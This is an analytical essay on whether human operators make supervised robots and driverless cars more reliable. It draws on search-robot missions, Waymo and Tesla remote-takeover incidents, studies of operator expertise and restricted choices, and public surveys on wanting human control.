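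Over all the missions, the robots covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% further with an operator. They also found their first object sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But operators who were directing robots took longer to look at what the robots had found (1 minute 43 seconds after detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds) and then to submit it for scoring (another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds). Part of this delay may reflect extra work, because only these operators could correct an object's label or position before submitting it. The researchers also hadn't told anyone to be quick.

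There is very little evidence on safety. The researchers counted two safety events with an operator and three without, and described this as a 34% reduction in the rate. With only five events, a split at least this favourable to operators would happen half the time even if operators had no effect.

The lists of objects found in each mission give rough estimates of the terms in the formula. The robots found 79 of 96 objects by themselves, so r is about 0.82. With an operator, they found 13 of the 17 they had missed, so d·f is about 0.76, and missed two of the 79 they had found, so w is about 0.03. This is well below the break-even w of about 0.16, which suggests that the operators made the robots more reliable. But this calculation credits the operator with every difference between two missions, and a robot that happens to take a different route in each will find different objects with or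 without an operator. Also, seven of the 13 extra objects come from the mission in which the robots failed to get past the narrow gap.

People were still involved when no operator directed the robots. The robots' software raised so many false alarms that a person had to confirm every object, and someone walked behind each robot ready to stop it. Comparing the missions therefore shows what directing the robots adds, but not what would happen if nobody were involved. The operator-directed mission always came first, so the operator already knew the course when confirming objects in the later one.

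### How operators came to trust the robots

After watching the robots work by themselves, the two operators said they trusted them more and would take over less often. One said that the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for", though less efficient than when he could step in. After a different mission, an operator said he had expected the robots' choice of route to leave them too little time, but that they had covered the course anyway.

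An operator who always steps in never finds out what the robot would have done, which may be why people with 100 missions' experience still had this to learn. One of them recommended that new operators start by watching the robots search alone.

Although the operators trusted the robots more, they still saw the robots' limits. After the mission in which the robots found only seven objects, the operator said that the course had needed someone to help the robots through. The operators often couldn't tell what the robots were trying to do, and one said that the system's reliability was "still not there". But the evidence comes from interviews with two people, at least one of whom belonged to the team that set up the experiments.

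The interviews also suggest why an operator might spoil a success. Some takeovers depend on the operator's state of mind as well as the robot's performance. One operator said he had wanted to take over more often because he was in a bad mood. Asked why he switched to steering a robot directly, an operator mentioned "panic" and knowing that there were still objects to find.

On an earlier cave run, operators' lack of confidence in the robots made the robots less reliable in fact. The operators took over and caused the robots to roll over, which damaged the hardware.

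### Takeovers that went wrong on the road

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board about an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, in which nobody was hurt. A Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software then sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

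The agent spoiled a correct response, although the software was evidently unsure, since it asked for help. The incident doesn't show that the cars would do better without remote agents. Waymo cars had received at least two dozen violations for passing school buses in Austin when the Board opened its investigation, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had tried to solve the problem with a software update, which suggests that the software was also making mistakes.

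Tesla's remote operators can take over the driving of a car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a report by the website Electrek, lists five collisions that followed such takeovers. The known speeds were all below 10 miles per hour. In a July 2025 case that Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also describes, the employee in the car asked for help, and the remote operator then drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence.

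That car was already stuck, so the operator made a failure worse rather than causing one. The formula misses this because it counts a stuck car and a crashed car as the same failure. Tesla also doesn't disclose how often its remote operators take over, and five collisions would be alarming in 50 takeovers but might be acceptable in 50,000.

Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only give recommendations, which the car's software can accept or reject. The school bus incident shows that a recommendation can still lead the software to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

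### Less experienced operators

The search missions tested robots from 2022, and only with experts. If the software has improved since then, operators have fewer failures to fix, and their own mistakes could more easily outweigh the help they give. Operators who made the robots more reliable in 2022 may therefore no longer do so.

The follow-up, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens with less skilled operators, but it doesn't settle this question because it uses software from the same competition. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot in each tunnel and could step in once, by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers then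 ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would cover.

Experienced and intermediate operators improved on the coverage the robot achieved alone. Novices made no significant improvement, and some reduced coverage. Novices also intervened earlier, while experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover by itself. After one takeover, an experienced operator thought the robot might have recovered if given longer.

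In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with people's help. It made no serious mistake until late in the mission, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Most presumably stepped in when nothing important was wrong, or missed the one moment when they could have helped.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks. The analysis apparently treats each person's results from four tunnels as if they came from four different people. Even so, the overall difference in coverage between the groups was only just significant (p = .036), which fits poorly with p-values below .001 for some of the individual comparisons.

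Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, intermediates at 4.2 and experienced operators at 6.8, although only 19 of the 27 people answered. A confident operator's assurance that everything is under control is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Most people, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Asking could raise d without raising w, because the operator would leave the robot alone until it asked. But this only works if the robot can detect its own failures, and the robot that chose the wrong tunnel gave no sign of a problem. In Sousa Silva and colleagues' resource game, people rated a robot that asked questions as less able to plan, so asking for help could make a robot more reliable but seem less competent.

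### Giving the operator fewer choices

Restricting what operators can do is another way to stop them from spoiling successes. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people recruited online. Each person monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds after an alarm, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

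A simulated support system let some people choose any of the six actions and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. In the first nine situations, it always left a correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

People with only one available action made better and faster choices than everyone else. Those with two, four or six did not differ significantly from one another. Perhaps the system mostly removed options that people would have avoided anyway.

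The better choices in the one-action group are hardly evidence of better oversight, because the single action was always correct in the nine situations that counted. People could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time, so in effect the support system made the decision. If the system had been wrong, a person with one option could have rejected its action but not chosen a better one. The experiment can't show whether people with more options would have caught the system's mistakes, because the one crash built into it was unavoidable whatever they chose.

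People with one option also felt less responsible for that last crash, felt less that they had caused it, and felt less knowledgeable about it. Feelings of responsibility again didn't differ significantly between two, four and six options, so a little choice seems to be enough for people to feel responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change with the number of options. The results for the support system are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its tests showed a difference between the groups with one and six options.

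This matters if an organisation employs an operator partly so that someone is responsible. According to Faas and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if they understand the situation well enough and helped to cause the outcome. An operator who can only approve what the software has chosen may meet neither condition, yet onlookers may still blame the operator when something goes wrong.

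Participants in all the groups could reject every action, but they did so in less than 2% of decisions. Since rejecting everything couldn't save the drone, Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, one that is available but makes no useful difference. The operator in the car park may also have a pseudo-choice if their only control stops the robot halfway between the attacker and the victim.

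The people in this experiment weren't drone operators, and their decisions had no real consequences. Professionals might feel responsible even when they have only one option, because it is their job, or they might feel less responsible after approving thousands of actions without a problem.

### What helps and hinders overseers

Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI, including robots. They concluded that these teams work best when people know what to expect from the AI, can adjust its autonomy at different stages of a task, and get information that helps them decide when to rely on it but doesn't overload them. Earlier research in military settings had found poor monitoring, weak situational awareness and badly judged trust. The review covers very different kinds of system and did not formally assess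 the quality of the studies, so it is more useful for identifying what to look for than for estimating how much each measure helps.

Some of these problems arose in the search missions. An operator said he had no direct way of knowing when a robot's motor had failed and had to notice that the robot hadn't moved. An alert would have raised d. He also couldn't attend to anything else while steering one robot, so he could miss one failure while fixing another. Both operators found directing the robots more mentally demanding than watching them. But watching could be distracting too, and one operator confirmed some objects late because he had been "distracted by robots doing cool things".

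Even useful information can do harm if it makes an operator step in more often. A screen that shows every hesitation of the robot might help an expert foresee a failure but prompt a novice to take over unnecessarily. The change in R is a better measure of such a screen than the change in d, because w can rise along with d.

### When higher ratings are deserved

Overtrust means trusting something more than its performance justifies. If people rate the robot and operator together, a higher rating for oversight is justified when w is below its break-even value, but the increase should be no larger than the improvement from r to R. In the illustrative example with w = 0.02, the success rate rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Someone who assumes that the operator catches every failure and never interferes will expect a success rate of 1.00, which is overtrust even though the operator does help.

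The bonus is harder to justify if people rate the robot itself, as they are meant to on the MDMT. An operator who fixes the robot's failures raises R but not r. The robot's own success rate can rise if the operator gives it easier tasks, as when an operator in the search missions kept the robots away from a play area where they might fall. It is then fair to call the robot more dependable in the places where it works, but not to expect the same dependability if the operator leaves.

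Overtrust can also affect operators. Someone who trusts the robot more will probably interfere less, which lowers w, but may also watch less carefully, which lowers d. In the illustrative example, if w falls from 0.06 to 0.02 while d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, R still rises from 0.894 to 0.906. But for an operator who already had w = 0.02, the same fall in d would reduce R from 0.930 to 0.906. More trust therefore improves reliability when the operator has been interfering too much, but reduces it when the operator already interferes little. The two experts in the search missions may well have needed to trust the robot more, but a novice who gains confidence after a few good missions may not.

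A supervised robot is most likely to deserve a bonus when it still fails fairly often, its failures develop slowly enough for someone to notice, and an experienced operator has real choices and few other robots to watch. The search robots met most of these conditions on the difficult courses, but the operator added little on the easy ones. Onlookers didn't rate the robots in any of these studies, so the results can't show how often people overtrust a supervised robot.

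The security robot in the car park might need help within seconds. The search operators took more than a minute, on average, to look at an object a robot had found. They would surely react faster to a fight, but an operator watching another screen may not see it in time. People who hear only that the robot has an operator don't know how many screens the operator is watching, how experienced the operator is or how often takeovers go wrong, so they have no good way to tell whether their higher ratings are deserved.

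## What people say in surveys about supervised robots

People can want a robot to have an operator without knowing how good operators are. In a September 2026 Plus One Robotics survey of Americans, 57.5% of those who were uncomfortable with robots doing certain tasks said they would be more comfortable if a trained person could monitor the robot or step in. The company sells robots that remote operators support, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

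The survey recorded what people say they want. Respondents predicted how their feelings about robots in general would change, whereas participants in the experiments rated a particular robot.

The 57.5% figure excludes everyone who was already comfortable. If 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with a task, 57.5% of them would be about 35% of all respondents. Some of the others might like the robot less if a stranger could watch through its cameras, but the figure doesn't measure how many. People who said they would be "more comfortable" might also still be uncomfortable, since a change from very uncomfortable to fairly uncomfortable would count.

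### Independent polls on human control

Most independent polls about human control of robots concern driverless cars. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a poll of 2,081 US consumers in late March by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers 1,112 US adult citizens in early May.

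| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Batur and Pendyala | How far people agree that they want to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something goes wrong | 74% agree somewhat or strongly |
| Hawkins | How people feel about Tesla removing human safety monitors from its robotaxis, and whether it should be allowed to offer rides without one on board | 84% are uncomfortable; 81% say it should not be allowed |
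| YouGov | Which items on a list people see as drawbacks of a driverless taxi, compared with one that a person drives | 59% technical malfunctions; 53% difficulty handling unexpected situations; 49% lack of human assistance |

None of these questions is about a remote operator. Batur and Pendyala asked people about taking control themselves, and the Tesla questions were about an employee in the car. The "human assistance" on YouGov's list could mean help with luggage. JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* now covers what people who have ridden in or seen robotaxis think of remote-operator support, which is closer to what a buyer or regulator needs to know.

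The Tesla figures may also overstate how much people want monitors in general. The same poll showed respondents Tesla's crash record next to Waymo's, and 87% said they were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. If they saw the record before the questions about monitors, removing the monitors would have looked reckless to them.

Prolific North's *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals* reports a survey by the technology company Hexagon. When asked to choose between a human and a robot to care for the sick, the elderly or children, 71% of adults chose a human and 12% chose a robot. The question didn't offer a robot supervised by a nurse, which some of the 71% might accept.

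### When people want a robot to act by itself

How much human control people want also depends on the situation. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (2026), Mital, Gnisa and colleagues put up posters of four dilemmas in a busy public space in Karlsruhe, Germany, during a five-day event. In each, a robot (either Pepper or NAO, a smaller humanoid) could act by itself or turn to other people.

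| Situation | Robot | Act | Turn to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road at rush hour | Pepper | Stop the child | Inform the parents |
| An elderly woman struggles to find change at a busy checkout | Pepper | Help her pay | Ask other customers |
| Two children start fighting at school, with no staff in sight | NAO | Separate them | Call a teacher |
| Two patients urgently need care in a pandemic, and resources are scarce | NAO | Decide who gets treated first | Wait for a doctor |

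Visitors picked an option and wrote its possible consequences on a coloured sticky note. They left 65 notes but used the colours inconsistently, so Mital and colleagues couldn't count the choices and looked for common themes instead.

Many visitors wanted the robot to stop the child in the road immediately. In the hospital, where lives were also at stake, several said that only a human should decide. High stakes don't always make people want a robot to act. With the child, the right action is obvious and only speed matters, whereas people disagree about which patient should come first.

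Visitors were more hesitant about the school fight and suggested that the robot watch, give a verbal warning or fetch an adult. Mital and colleagues infer that people's acceptance depends partly on whether they think the robot can interpret what is happening. This is a judgement of competence, but a narrower one than the MDMT measures.

The car park attack is as urgent as the child in the road and may be as hard to interpret as the school fight. People might therefore want an operator to check who is attacking whom, but without the robot waiting for permission while someone is being hurt. An operator who can veto the robot's actions would meet both wishes better than one who has to approve each action.

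The exhibit provides no real evidence about the effect of the robot's form. The abstract lists form among the influences on visitors' expectations, but according to the findings, the notes did not distinguish between Pepper and NAO. Each situation also appeared with only one of the two robots, so any difference between them could have come from the situation. Visitors saw only pictures of the robots.

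Mital and colleagues collected no information about who the visitors were. Families could discuss the dilemmas before writing, so the notes are not 65 independent opinions. The robot could turn to parents, customers, teachers and doctors, who all had their own role in the situation. Visitors might have been less willing to defer to an operator they had never met.

### When people learn that a robot has remote operators

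A remote operator can cause concern, as with Neo, a home robot made by 1X. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal journalist. For complicated chores such as cleaning a bathroom, the owner has to let a 1X employee with a virtual reality headset control the robot and use its cameras. 1X says it has privacy safeguards, but Fortune still presented the arrangement as a camera-equipped robot watching people at home. This is one publication's reaction, so it can't show how many customers would share it.

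Polls suggest that privacy could matter to people about as much as performance. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 1,247 US adults about household robots, 49% were worried about reliability and performance, and 48% about privacy and data security. A human operator might ease worries about reliability but add to those about privacy. *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 US consumers by the consulting firm Altman Solon, also found that privacy invasion, misuse and malfunctions were among the main moral concerns.

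Some people may like robots because they think nobody is watching. In YouGov's 2026 poll on driverless cars, 26% chose "more privacy" as an advantage of a driverless taxi, and only 15% chose "less privacy" as a disadvantage. Those who expect more privacy might feel misled if they learned that remote staff could see into the car.

There is very little direct evidence on how people react when they discover that a robot they thought was acting alone has a human operator. Participants in Fallahi and colleagues' experiment rated the "remotely controlled" Pepper robot as less sincere, but they had heard about the operator before they met it.

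An experiment could separate a dislike of operators from a dislike of being misled. Everyone would watch the same robot and then rate it. One group would learn about its operator before watching, while a second group would be told that the robot was autonomous and learn about the operator only after watching, but before rating it. If the second group gave lower ratings, the false description would be the likely reason, since both groups would know about the operator when they rated the robot. Participants should rate the company separately, because they may feel that the company lied to them and still think the robot works well.

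### Why "more comfortable" does not mean "more competent"

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people who had ridden in a driverless car, about 7% of the sample, were just as likely to want manual control as people who hadn't. But riders were about three times as likely to trust that AI-powered transport is more reliable.

About one in five people overall expressed trust in the technology, which implies a little over half of riders and about one in six of everyone else. If roughly three quarters of riders also want manual control, at least a quarter of riders must both trust the technology and want control. Wanting an override is therefore not a reliable sign that someone thinks the machine is incompetent, or that they would think it more competent with one. Riding may not have caused the trust, since people who already trusted the cars were presumably more willing to get into one.

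The poll that Hawkins describes also separates comfort from safety. When people had to assume that robotaxis were "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider using one. Offered such a robotaxi or a taxi with a human driver, 56% chose the human and 12% the robotaxi. If people wanted a human only to prevent accidents, the assurance of safety should have removed most of this preference. But some respondents may not have believed the assurance, and others may value a driver who can help with bags or take a different route.

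People may even prefer a machine because it is less capable. EEDesignIt's *Robot Acceptance Around the World* reports a survey of 8,000 people in five countries by the robotics company United Robotics, in which 79% preferred machines that depend on humans to function. This dependence makes a machine less capable, but people who fear that robots will take their jobs or get out of control could find it comforting.

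Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, point to another reason for wanting control. A very autonomous robot can weaken its user's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's surroundings. An override that the user controls could restore this feeling even if the robot never fails. A remote employee steering the robot can't restore it and may weaken it. Support for personal overrides is therefore weak evidence that people support remote operators.

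Wanting control can also be a temporary precaution. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), participants judged a driverless car in different traffic scenes. A preliminary analysis suggested that their trust stayed fairly stable across scenes, but the level of autonomy they preferred varied greatly. One participant planned to take over until the car had proved itself, then "let it do its thing". Another was willing to trust the car but would stay ready to correct its mistakes.

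Doubts about reliability are still common, and some come from people who have watched robots work. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) describes a public demonstration with 333 visitors, in which robots did physical support tasks without human supervision. Visitors were mainly hesitant about whether the robots could complete tasks consistently, and much less about cost or human-like interaction. An operator might have eased these doubts, but the visitors didn't see a supervised version to compare.

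Opinions formed without experience of robots may also change quickly. *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises a Forbes survey that classed 78% of people as detractors of humanoid robots. Of the small number who had met one, 88% reported a positive experience. People who like robots may be more likely to seek them out, so the meeting may not have changed their minds. Someone could also have a positive experience and still think the robot was clumsy.

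### How mentioning a safeguard affects the answer

People can easily approve of a safeguard when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. The Plus One Robotics question mentions a trained person who can step in, but not the delay while that person responds, the cameras they need or the mistakes they might make. Respondents gain nothing by rejecting the safeguard, and doing so may feel careless. The question's wording also suggests that the robot might need watching.

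To respond to the statement about manual control in Batur and Pendyala's survey, people had to imagine that something had already gone wrong. Some people also tend to agree with statements whatever they are about. The manual control statement and one saying that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport were equally popular, and more people agreed with them than with any of the other four statements. Both offer a form of control and mention no drawback.

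A pollster can reduce this problem by asking each person about only one version of the robot. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* found that 71% of US adults would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable. The question as reported did not mention an operator. A pollster could ask half of a new sample the same question and ask the other half about a driverless car that a remote operator monitors. With 1,000 people in each half, the poll would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 28.5% in the share who would be at least somewhat comfortable.

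Another group could read about a different safeguard, such as a yearly inspection. If that raised comfort just as much, people would be responding to any reassurance, not specifically to an operator. All the groups should also rate how reliable and skilled the car seems, to show whether these ratings rise with comfort.

People also have to imagine whatever the question leaves vague. Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants* criticises an earlier survey for never asking people what they thought a "robot" was, when the word could mean anything from an automated telephone caller to a self-driving car. "A trained person" is similarly vague, and the word "trained" encourages respondents to picture someone who notices problems in time and knows how to fix them.
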